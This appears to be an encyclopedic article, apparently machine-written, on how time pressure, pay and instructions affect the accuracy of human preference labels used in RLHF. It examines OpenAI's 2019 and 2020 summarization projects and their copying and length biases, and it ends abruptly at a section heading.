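# Effect of per-comparison time limits on the accuracy of preference labels

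## What a preference label records and how time affects it

A preference label records which of two or more outputs a person judged better, when an AI system produced them all for the same input. Companies collect tens of thousands of these labels to train language models and to rank finished ones. The person choosing, called a labeler, is often a paid worker and may have anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for each comparison. Researchers have suspected since at least 2019 that fast comparisons produce worse labels, which matters because models can learn errors from the labels they are trained on.

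Preference labels became important through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that contributed heavily to the success of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now part of a longer process called post-training. Developers can reward correct answers directly when a computer can check them, as in mathematics, but they still use human comparisons for style, tone and other qualities that nobody can put into a formula.

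### From a comparison to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of the work, drawn at random from the project at OpenAI. A Reddit user has written about 270 words on fleas. The family has tried a string of treatments, and the user writes in the opening sentence that "nothing has worked". Two sentences later, the user says that a drug called Comfortis does work. However, the user has read of dogs reacting badly to it and wants to know how dangerous it is.

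A language model has written two summaries of this post, and a labeler has to pick one. Summary A begins "Fleas are developing resistance to most flea control products (including Comfortis)", which reverses what the user wrote about the drug. Summary B begins "Nothing has worked on our fleas", which is also wrong, though it ends with a request for information about Comfortis, as the post does. Both summaries read smoothly and are about 33 words long, so only a labeler who reads the post will notice the errors. One who stops after the user's first sentence will think summary B is right.

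Labelers on that project marked their choice on a nine-point scale of confidence, but training used only the direction of the choice. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, which assigns a numerical score to any output. Write *x* for the post and *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of summary *y*. The reward model's estimate of the chance that a labeler prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

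Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log *P* over those choices.

In the last stage, the language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model so that its summaries score higher. The developers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model becomes very different from its original version, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data.

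People play a small part in the reinforcement learning stage. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used at most 60,000 human labels to train a reward model, then two million outputs for reinforcement learning. If labelers favor a feature for a bad reason, the reward model can learn to score it highly, and the language model then produces more of it. In the 2019 project, that feature was whole sentences copied from the source.

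### What "little time" can mean

Four different pressures go by the name of time pressure, and evidence about one of them is often weak evidence about the others.

A time limit is a cap that the interface enforces on a single item. A former worker on the platform Outlier describes one in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers that the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity ran between April and July 2025. The worker says that on some projects a task expired after a set maximum, such as an hour, and the worker then got nothing for it.

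Time spent, which is how long a person took with or without a limit, is easy to record but hard to interpret. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) told 300 people to read carefully and re-read whatever they liked. The screen blurred all text except where the mouse pointed, so the researchers could follow the reading. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses. They often decided before reaching the end of a response, and they skipped more of the response they rejected. People who disagreed with each other had read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word) than people who agreed (315).

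Close calls probably both slow labelers down and divide them, so it would be a mistake to conclude that slow reading makes labels worse. De Langis and colleagues link the longer times to uncertainty. Time spent reflects both the labeler's diligence and the difficulty of the item. To separate the two, an experimenter has to set the time rather than let labelers choose it.

Pay per item discourages slow work without forbidding it, since a labeler who takes twice as long earns half as much per hour. Even the participants in the mouse-tracking experiment received a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. An hourly wage does not always remove the pressure. In the union survey, 69% of respondents had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of those thought the estimates were often too short for accurate work. A rater at the contractor Telus described a five-minute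 estimate for checking a YouTube video, under which someone who took ten minutes was paid for five.

About a third of respondents reported skipping or escalating tasks every week because the estimated time was too short. When this happens, time pressure also affects which items a worker labels. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited through social media and worker networks, and their respondents did many kinds of data work besides comparisons, so the percentages may not apply to preference labeling in general.

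Turnaround time is how soon a whole batch of labels must come back to the developers. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training, and the training run paused whenever the labels fell behind. They asked their supplier, the labeling company Scale AI, for very fast turnaround. A supplier can meet such a demand by assigning more people, each of whom might still take ten minutes over a comparison, or by hurrying them, so the deadline alone does not determine how long each comparison takes. Many later projects have run at a slower pace. Lambert describes a typical contract as delivering weekly batches over about six weeks.

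### Two measures of accuracy and two kinds of error

Most summaries have no answer key, so researchers instead use an agreement rate, which is how often a labeler picks the same output as a researcher who has judged the pair carefully. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the 2019 project, labelers chose among four outputs, so guessing would give 25%. Researchers in that project agreed with each other on 61% to 62% of items and with labelers on 38% to 44%. Because the baselines differ, the percentages from the two projects are not directly comparable.

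Careful researchers often disagree with each other, and results from the 2020 project suggest that one of them has often overlooked something. Agreement among the project's researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other, although discussion also makes people conform. If researchers disagree because their tastes differ, a labeler who disagrees with a researcher has not necessarily made a mistake.

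Agreement also fails to reveal errors that the researcher and the labeler share, which is a worse limitation. If both miss the words "including Comfortis", they agree and are both wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related point about instructions. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give very consistent labels for a quality that the developers may not have had in mind.

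The alternative is a gold answer, which someone has established as correct through careful, untimed work. Multiple-choice questions about a passage and mathematics problems can both have one. Researchers can then score labels by counting how many match the gold answers, and an error that everyone shares still counts as an error. However, gold answers are available for a narrower range of tasks. In an ordinary comparison, as Lambert points out, the chosen output is often just better than the alternative shown, and both may be incorrect. An experiment with gold answers therefore tests a related but different task, and readers have to judge how far its result applies to ordinary comparisons.

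Some answers treated as gold only record agreement among labelers. In 2019, Scale AI monitored its freelancers with hidden test items, which it built by keeping cases on which several trusted labelers agreed. This selection probably favors easy cases, where hurried labelers make the fewest mistakes.

Mistakes also differ in how pooling labels affects them. Random errors vary from person to person. One labeler misreads summary A and another misreads summary B, so the errors largely cancel over many labels. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three labelers instead of a single label, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They usually collected only one label per comparison, though, and relied on the reward model to average out mistakes across the dataset.

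Systematic error consists of mistakes that most people make in the same direction, such as favoring the longer summary. Pooling labels does not remove this error, and adding more labels makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this distinction to working conditions. They argue that if stress or distress shifts many labelers' judgments the same way, the shift survives pooling and enters the reward model, and checks based on agreement can miss it. They offer this as a hypothesis, without new data, and discuss strain rather than time limits. The reasoning also applies to time limits, since everyone working under the same thirty-second limit faces the same temptation to take a shortcut.

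Some evidence suggests that unreliable labels are biased in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people from existing datasets of human ratings, the average harm rating shifted by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Errors that cancelled out would not have shifted it that much. They also say time pressure causes snap judgments, but they did not test this.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

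The hypothesis about time is that surface cues take less time to notice than content takes to check. A surface cue is a feature that a person can see without checking the content, such as length, formatting or a familiar sentence from the source. In the flea example, the post and both summaries total about 336 words. At the pace of the readers in the mouse-tracking experiment, roughly a third of a second per word, reading everything once takes just under two minutes, and reading only the summaries takes about twenty seconds. A labeler with a thirty-second limit can read the summaries but not the post, and has to choose based on the summaries alone. Checking a long answer with citations or code would take far longer, but its length and layout would still be visible at a glance.

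Psychologists have long known that people who answer faster tend to make more mistakes. The hypothesis here is that with less time, labelers will rely more on surface cues, which would make much of the added error systematic.

Preference data does contain such leanings. Lambert lists known biases toward long answers, certain formatting and strong openings. The last would fit with readers who decide halfway through. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reversed which output was longer in 300 further pairs, had annotators judge them, and estimated that about 66% of the annotators' above-chance preference for the better output was associated with length. The paper warns against calling all of this bias, because the better outputs in its material also tended to be longer. People may prefer longer outputs however quickly they judge, so this figure cannot show what a time limit does.

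In the mouse-tracking experiment, people who agreed had read about the same share of the words (58%) as people who disagreed (57%), so skimming was not associated with disagreement. This seems to fit the hypothesis poorly, but two skimmers who follow the same cue will agree with each other, and the experiment had no gold answers to check their labels against.

Similar labels can also have causes other than a shortage of time. One is that labelers follow their instructions. In 2019, OpenAI told labelers to mark down inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying, so a labeler who chose a copied but accurate summary was following the instructions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many labeling protocols leave the criteria underspecified, especially for expert labelers, and leave the reward model to infer them. A labeler who isn't asked to check citations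 may not open them, whether the time limit is one minute or twenty.

Labels may also be inaccurate because workers lack expertise. Only 13% of the workers in the union survey said they never received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Extra time will not help someone judge a proof in a field they never studied, unless they can use it to look things up.

Labelers may also have no reason to try harder. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models labeling as a contract in which each gain in label quality takes the worker more effort than the last. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a similar model and adds that the company cannot control effort directly, so it has to rely on monitoring and pay. A labeler in that position who gets a longer limit will finish early.

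Several of these explanations can hold for the same workforce, and records of time spent can't distinguish them, since a bored labeler and a rushed one may both answer in fifteen seconds. The cleanest test randomly assigns labelers to different time limits while keeping instructions and pay the same. It also needs gold answers and some pairs in which the cue points to the worse output. If extra time improves accuracy mainly on those pairs, hurried labelers were relying on the cue. If it improves accuracy equally on all pairs, haste mostly added random error. If it doesn't improve accuracy at all, the rival explanations become more likely.

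## Labelers who preferred copied sentences, 2019

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI found that labelers strongly preferred summaries made of sentences copied whole from the source, and suggested that the labelers had been taking a shortcut to save time. The researchers had used human choices to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks: continuing book passages cheerfully, continuing them with vivid physical detail, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In the summarization tasks, the model learned to copy.

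### The comparisons and the half-hour turnaround

In each summary comparison, the labeler saw a post or article of up to 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and four summaries of up to 75 tokens each, and picked the best summary. Ziegler and colleagues offered four summaries instead of two to spread the effort of reading the source over more options. At their maximum lengths, the source and summaries total 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, which would take more than three minutes to read at the pace of the people in the mouse-tracking experiment.

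Labelers had short instructions to read the text and select the best summary. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad one included information not in the text or, for news, quotations that did not appear word for word in the article. No rule discouraged copying, and a copied sentence satisfied the accuracy rules almost automatically. The researchers also gave Scale AI about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves, so labelers had some guidance beyond the written rules.

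According to OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the wait between generating a sample and receiving its label was typically about 30 minutes. Ziegler and colleagues also kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with Scale AI at any time. If both figures held throughout a training run, labelers were returning about 2,000 labels an hour. That would take about 110 people working at once at 200 seconds per comparison, or 17 at 30 seconds. The paper reports neither the number of labelers nor the time they spent, so either pace is possible.

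### What the labelers chose

To evaluate the finished models, the researchers took 1,024 posts or articles from each dataset and produced a summary of each from two sources. Three labelers chose the better summary under the same instructions as in training, and the majority decided. Below, the "trained model" is GPT-2 trained on 60,000 labels, and the "supervised model" is GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written reference summaries, without preference labels. Lead-3 copies the first three sentences of the text without using a model.

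| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model against supervised model | 97% to 3% | 80% to 20% |
| Trained model against human-written references | 96% to 4% | 84% to 16% |
| Trained model against lead-3 | 45% to 55% | 40% to 60% |
| Lead-3 against human-written references | 97% to 3% | 89% to 11% |

Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones, but they liked summaries made by a simple rule for copying sentences from the source text even more. Ziegler and colleagues called the model's win over the human summaries "worrisome".

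Labelers who guessed would split their votes evenly, so random error cannot produce margins like these. If the three votes on each Reddit post were independent and each had the same chance of favoring lead-3, a 97% win rate would mean about 90% of individual votes went to lead-3. The preference was therefore systematic, though the votes alone cannot show whether it was a mistake.

The next table shows the copying rates from the blog post and the results of an accuracy check that the researchers did themselves on 30 items from each dataset. A summary passed if the source supported every statement in it.

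| Source of the summaries | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 4% | 8% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| Trained model | 71% | 98% | 26/30 | 29/30 |
| Supervised model, then trained on labels | 6% | 30% | 11/30 | 20/30 |
| Human-written references | 1% | 3% | not counted | not counted |

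Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because the models did not always copy from the start of the text. The trained model reused the first three words of a news article 78% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the article began with a label such as "Winner:". For Reddit posts, the rate fell from 28% to 0.2% when the post opened with "hi", "okay" or a similar word. However, GPT-2 had also skipped these openings before this training, so the researchers could not show that the reward model had learned more than to reward copying.

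### From a labeler's choice to a model's habit

The reward model learned from four-way choices through an extension of the two-way formula. If *b* is the summary that the labeler picked out of four, the estimated chance of that choice is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}$$

The label doesn't record why a labeler chose a summary. One labeler may read the whole post and pick a copied summary because it is the only accurate one of the four. Another may spot a familiar sentence and click. Both produce the same label, and the reward model learns from either one to score copying highly.

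Reinforcement learning then enlarges the preference. Let ρ(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the original GPT-2 would write summary *y*, and let β be the weight of the penalty for moving away from that original. The model that strikes the best balance between score and penalty writes each summary with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For news, the researchers set β to 0.1 and scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's output. If a copied summary scores 0.3 standard deviations higher than a paraphrase, the exponential term makes the copy about 20 times more likely, relative to the paraphrase, than it was before training. Actual training falls short of this ideal, but the formula shows how a moderate preference for copying in the labels can produce a model that copies almost every sentence.

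Collecting labels during training also reinforced the copying. Labelers judged new summaries from the model as it changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during a run on all the labels collected so far. GPT-2 had copied a little from the beginning, and labelers rewarded the copying, so later batches contained more of it for them to reward.

When the researchers began the same kind of training with the supervised model, which already paraphrased, the resulting model copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news. Labelers still preferred the pure copier to this model, by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news. But the pure copier was also far more accurate, so labelers might have preferred it even if they had read every word.

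### Accuracy or speed

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2's sentences were usually false when it used its own words and true when it copied, so labelers could have preferred the copies for their accuracy even if they weren't rushed.

That explanation is enough to explain the trained model's wins over other models, since the paraphrasing models often swapped names or merged sentences into false statements. The researchers thought it could not explain the wins over human-written summaries. OpenAI reported that they read those summaries and found them accurate and better than the model's at capturing the overall message. If that is right, labelers were rejecting the better of two accurate summaries.

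The second explanation is therefore that labelers were checking for copying because it is quick. The paper suggests that some labelers may use copying as a fast test of accuracy, and that those who rely on it can work quickly. The blog post goes further, stating that labelers "want to work as quickly as possible" and can do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

One of the paper's randomly drawn samples shows how the rule could go wrong. In the post, a Reddit user argues that nobody yet knows why some voting machines recorded more votes than officials reported. To show that the gap might be harmless, the user makes up a case in which a machine shows 120 votes and officials report 100 because 20 ballots had to be scanned again. The trained model copied this passage without the "E.g." in front of it, so the invented numbers read as a report of what happened. The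 human-written summary says that nobody knows what the problem was and that there is no basis for claiming it favors either candidate. A labeler who searched the post for the copied sentences would find them and be satisfied, but would have to read the post to see that they were only an example. The paper prints no labeler votes for this sample, so it illustrates the risk but is not evidence that labelers were misled.

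### The case for haste

The most direct support is the researchers' own reading of the references, which was informal. Their accuracy check covered four models but not the references, and they did not publish a count of how often they preferred a reference to a copy.

Agreement rates provide a second clue. Two of the researchers also judged 100 comparisons that five labelers had each answered.

| How often two people chose the same output of four | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
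|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

(The main text of the paper gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers on Reddit summaries, but its appendix shows that this is the figure for two labelers.)

If labelers had applied the researchers' standard but made more random mistakes, a labeler would agree with a researcher more often than with another labeler, because the researcher would make fewer mistakes. Agreement on the cheerful continuations fits this pattern. On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with researchers, which suggests that they shared a standard the researchers did not. But the gap is only 8 points, and the margins of error are wide enough that it could be chance. The sample also came from GPT-2 before training, when it copied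 only 4% of its sentences on Reddit, so any standard the labelers shared may not have been a preference for copied sentences.

The two continuation tasks used the same supplier as the summary tasks, but labelers had no source to check against, and a full comparison was at most about 160 tokens, a fifth of the length of a summary comparison. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description, and the researchers reported no comparable mismatch between the labels and their own standards. These results are consistent with problems arising when checking takes a lot of effort, but also with cheerfulness being easier to define than a good summary.

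Lead-3's narrow win over the smart copier suggests the same thing. A labeler who has read only the top of a post will recognize its first three sentences at once but will have to search for a sentence from the middle. News articles usually put their main points first, so lead-3 has a legitimate advantage on them. Reddit posts have no such convention, but lead-3 still won 55% to 45% on them.

Pay may also have influenced the labelers. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) reports that Scale AI typically tied workers' pay to speed and accuracy on Remotasks, the platform it launched in 2017 to recruit contractors. The article deals mainly with other kinds of labeling, such as marking up sensor data for self-driving cars, and does not mention the summaries. It makes the motive in OpenAI's post plausible but does not show how the 2019 labelers were paid.

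### What else could explain the choices

The researchers did not measure the effect of time. They set no time limit on comparisons, did not report how long labelers spent on them, and had no slower group for comparison. In some experiments, all the labels were for the original model's output, so training did not have to wait for new ones. But the researchers had expected to need live labels, so they collected the labels for these experiments under the fast-turnaround arrangement too. Comparing these experiments with the live-label ones therefore cannot be used to judge the effect of slower labeling.

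More time per comparison would not have fixed two problems with quality control. First, fast turnaround could have lowered quality without shortening any comparison, because some of a poor labeler's labels might already have been used to train the reward model by the time Scale AI identified that person. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished. Second, Scale AI built its hidden test items from the original model's summaries, so they became distinguishable from real items as the trained model changed. A labeler who noticed could have been careful on the tests and careless elsewhere.

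Labelers may also have used length as a cue. The researchers kept the models' summaries between 55 and 75 tokens and trimmed lead-3 in the same way, but the reference summaries had no minimum length. They did not adjust the votes for differences in length.

The human-written summaries may also have been worse than the researchers thought. The Reddit reference summaries were written by the posters themselves, who did not always try hard. One post in the paper's random samples is a long, heartfelt account of loving a musician's work and envying her talent. Its reference summary reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A careful labeler could reasonably prefer the trained model's summary, which copies several sentences about how the music moves the writer but leaves out the envy.

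Later research gives stronger reason to doubt the news references. Those in the CNN and Daily Mail dataset were originally bullet-point highlights displayed with the articles. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had annotators rate such references alongside summaries from a range of models. The annotators judged the references faithful to the article 84% of the time, compared with 99% for the best models, and rated them less coherent than most models' summaries.

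Those annotators were crowd workers and might have been rushing too. The experts in *SummEval* (2020) are harder to dismiss. Three people who had written academic work on summarization scored summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5, then went back over the scores on which they differed widely. After this second look they still rated lead-3 above the references on all four qualities:

| | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
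|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| References | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |

Many references contained stray material such as hyperlinks and teasers for other stories. *References Matter* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using software that compared the references with ten summaries crowd workers had written for each article. On measures of shared wording, the references scored below the models' summaries in all but one case. On one measure designed to capture meaning, the references ranked higher, but still below every summary by a large language model.

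*Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019) reports the opposite result. Crowd workers scored readability and relevance separately, and rated the human-written references highest on both, above the copied opening. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, so they were not obviously under less pressure than Scale AI's labelers. Labelers asked about relevance have to consider what a summary leaves out, while those asked for the best summary overall can judge by accuracy alone. The wording of the question may therefore matter as much as the time available to answer it.

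Haste is not needed to explain the news result, since experts who took a second look in the later ratings made the same choice. The Reddit result is more suggestive of haste. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that their hourly-paid labelers also preferred lead-3 to the news references, but that simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts. However, they had first filtered out very short and very long references. Haste could account for some of the 97% to 3% vote in 2019, but so could instructions that never mentioned copying and references that were sometimes jokes.

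Ziegler and colleagues concluded that poor data quality had probably limited their summaries, and that collecting labels during training had made the data worse. They planned to gather labels in large batches with a longer turnaround, which would leave time to catch bad labels before training on them. They also suggested that, instead of picking the best of four flawed summaries, labelers could describe or correct what is wrong with one, a task in which looking for copied sentences would help little.

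## Hourly pay, training and slower comparisons, 2020

OpenAI kept the reward model and reinforcement learning for its next summarization project but redesigned how people made comparisons. It explained in a blog post that labelers in 2019 had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, and that this had made the trained models worse. Stiennon and colleagues stopped collecting labels during training runs and instead sent out large batches of comparisons between runs. They also trained and supervised the labelers themselves. Each comparison offered two summaries of a Reddit post instead of four.

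### How the labelers worked

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labeling companies Scale AI and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they evaluated, so a labeler lost no pay by reading a long post twice.

New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers still kept only people who met minimums for both speed and agreement, and they fired the weakest performers as the project went on. They did not publish the speed threshold, so it is unclear whether it excluded only people who had stopped paying attention or some careful readers too.

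The instructions were more detailed than in 2019. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves and argued over the disagreements with a few early labelers. They then listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of weight: essence (whether it represented the post), clarity (whether it was easy to follow), accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Accuracy, the main strength of a copied sentence, came third.

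Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote a "naive interpretation" of each without seeing the post. The researchers found that this exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the post might miss. In the flea example, a labeler would write that, according to summary B, the family has found nothing that works, and then read in the post that Comfortis works. This step also makes the 2019 shortcut of searching for copied sentences harder, because labelers haven't seen the post yet.

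Labelers then marked their choice on the nine-point confidence scale. The researchers used these marks to calculate how confident each labeler had to be to agree with a researcher 80% of the time. They used these thresholds to select reliable labels for testing reward models.

Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labelers where they had differed from others. Labelers could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room, at office hours or on one-on-one video calls. To check whether labelers' standards were drifting, most batches also included comparisons between a fixed model's summaries and human-written ones, and the results stayed about the same throughout.

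### A rough time per comparison

Stiennon and colleagues did not report how long each comparison took. They released 64,832 comparisons and wrote that the training set had taken "thousands of labeler hours". The average would be just under two minutes per comparison if that means 2,000 hours, and a little over four and a half minutes if it means 5,000.

The range is wide because "thousands" is vague, and the division has other problems. The hours may include training, written interpretations and discussion. The released comparisons may not match the training set exactly. Labelers may also have judged several pairs for the same post, which would have saved them from rereading it each time.

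In OpenAI's next project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used many of the same labelers, again paid them by the hour, and logged their time. For a passage of about 600 tokens, labelers needed roughly 2.5 minutes to read and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. When they made three comparisons on one passage, the average time per comparison, including reading, fell to 1.8 minutes. Applied to the 2020 dataset, these rates give about 4,300 hours with one comparison per post and 1,900 hours with three. Both are close enough to the reported "thousands" of hours that we can't tell from that figure how many comparisons labelers made per post. The Reddit posts were somewhat shorter than the book passages, with a limit of 512 tokens, and their summaries were much shorter.

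Reading the flea post and both summaries once takes nearly two minutes at the pace of the mouse-tracking experiment. An average of two minutes would leave little time for writing interpretations, unless labelers relied on an earlier reading. The 2019 paper gives no times either, so the claim that labelers slowed down in 2020 is only an inference from the pay and the procedure.

### Agreement with the researchers

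On summaries written by one of the project's smaller models, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4 points). The margins of error overlap, so labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Over the whole training set, the estimated agreement between labelers and researchers was lower, at 73% (± 3 points), and ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest.

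The 2019 rate of 38% on Reddit summaries looks far worse, but those labelers chose among four summaries, and subtracting the rate for guessing does not make the two projects comparable. Suppose two people each score every summary, their scores follow a bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between one person's scores and the other's. The chance that they agree on a pair is then

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

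Agreement of 73% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. Under the same assumptions, those two people would pick the same summary out of four only about 55% of the time. The real comparisons in 2020 also differed because the summaries came from different models and the researchers left out cases in which either person was indifferent. Leaving out those cases removes close calls and raises the agreement rate.

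Comparing agreement rates within each project is more informative. On Reddit summaries in 2019, researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time and with labelers 38% of the time. In 2020 that gap was gone. However, the researchers had selected labelers who tended to agree with them and had explained their own choices to those labelers. The result shows that labelers had learned the researchers' standard, which would have happened to some extent however fast they worked.

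Some disagreements between labelers would remain however much time they had. In one post, a woman who grew up without her mother worries that she will cry while shopping for a wedding dress and that she will offend her future mother-in-law. Summary A includes doubts about trying on dresses, which she doesn't quite express. Summary B is accurate but leaves out most of what troubles her. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this case to show a conflict between accuracy and coverage, and both choices are defensible.

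Other disagreements were probably random error, since pooling three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Stiennon and colleagues also tried training reward models without the less confident labels, or without labels from the labelers who agreed least with others. Neither helped, and removing the less confident labels made the reward models worse, so the weaker labels evidently still carried information. But the researchers tested the reward models on labels from the same workforce, so the test would not have revealed a mistake that most labelers shared.

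### The labelers still preferred lead-3

On a scale from 1 to 7, the careful labelers of 2020 gave lead-3 summaries, which copy the first three sentences of a news article, an average of 6.23 and the human-written references 5.54. This suggests that haste did not cause the 2019 labelers' preference for copied sentences.

Lead-3 summaries averaged 475 characters, against 314 for the references. The researchers estimated that Lead-3's score would fall to 5.68 if its summaries were as short as the references. Length therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the gap in scores, though some of that advantage is deserved, because a longer summary can cover more of the article.

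The researchers suspected a mistake and reviewed 143 of the judgments themselves. In 20 of them, labelers had rated lead-3 at least three points higher, while the references had won by a similar margin in only seven. Of the 20 losing references, 13 left out a key point of the article, often because the writer had assumed readers would see the headline, which the dataset does not include. Ten contained information not in the article. The labelers' written explanations made sense, and the researchers concluded that the judgments were reasonable.

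This review mostly examined cases in which lead-3 won easily, where bad references were most likely, so it provides less evidence about the rest. But without those 20 cases, the references would have gained about half a point on lead-3, closing most of the original gap of 0.69. Labelers favored lead-3 on news under two quite different arrangements, and the second time a slow check by the researchers supported them.

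Simple copying now scored poorly on Reddit posts, and better reference summaries could explain the reversal even if the labelers had not changed. The researchers kept only human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, after finding that those under 16 tokens were usually bad, and removed any that began with "Edit" or "Update".

Length remained a surface cue. OpenAI reported that its labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the maximum length. Labelers preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length.

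A separate test suggests how this preference grew in training. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people then compared the versions. They preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, but only 76.4% when the edit shortened the summary. The larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, but only 62.6% when the edit shortened the summary. Edits that shorten a summary may be smaller improvements, which could explain the drop among people but not why the reward model's drop was more than twice as large.

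### How much of the improvement came from time

The 2020 project is good evidence that OpenAI's combined changes brought labelers into line with the researchers, but weak evidence about the effect of time. Pay, instructions, training, selection, feedback, the number of options and the references all changed together, and no group of labelers had the new training but the old pay or a shorter time. Hourly pay removed one reason to hurry, but labelers still had to meet a minimum speed.

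The book project provides weak evidence that instructions mattered a good deal. Wu and colleagues told labelers to treat each summary's length as a budget and to choose the one that used its budget better, and found that length had an insignificant effect on quality ratings. The labelers overlapped with those of 2020 and the pay was again hourly, so the most obvious change was in the instructions. The texts and the allowed lengths also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

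Slower labeling also produced fewer comparisons in the same number of hours. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. A team with fixed labeler hours could get that gain by halving the time per comparison, provided the labels did not get much worse. Stiennon and colleagues themselves chose quantity when they collected one label for most pairs instead of three. They did not measure how much worse the labels would get at half the time, so they could not tell whether their careful procedure was worth the extra time.

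### Two later approaches to checking

Comparisons can take less time when labelers have less text to check. Reading a full book takes a labeler more than 12 hours, so Wu and colleagues had a model summarize short passages, then summarize those summaries, and so on until it had summarized the whole book. At each level, labelers compared two outputs against only the text being summarized. This made a judgment more than 50 times faster than reading and summarizing the whole book. But labelers at higher levels could not see events that a lower summary had dropped or garbled. They also agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

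Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) accepted slow comparisons instead in *WebGPT*. Their model answered questions by searching the web and citing what it found. Contractors read both answers and their references, rated the trustworthiness of the sources, marked how well each claim was supported, and then chose the more useful answer. An average comparison took about ten minutes, so the 21,548 comparisons must have taken roughly 3,600 hours. For most of the project, contractors had to complete every step in only a tenth of their comparisons and could skip everything but the final choice in the rest.

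The arrangements otherwise resembled those of 2020, with hourly pay, a paid trial of a few hours, and about 100 comparisons that every labeler and the researchers completed. A survey asked contractors whether they had found shortcuts for working faster. Labelers agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. If one person gave a neutral answer and the other a firm one, that counted as half an agreement.

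During the ten minutes, contractors had to judge whether a reference or common knowledge supported a claim, without researching whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues found that labelers had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. They also warned that the procedure rewards models for choosing references that look convincing. If most labelers accept the same plausible but unreliable source, the error is systematic, and a longer limit for the same task would not necessarily remove it.

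### Minutes and pay in the datasets of 2025 and 2026

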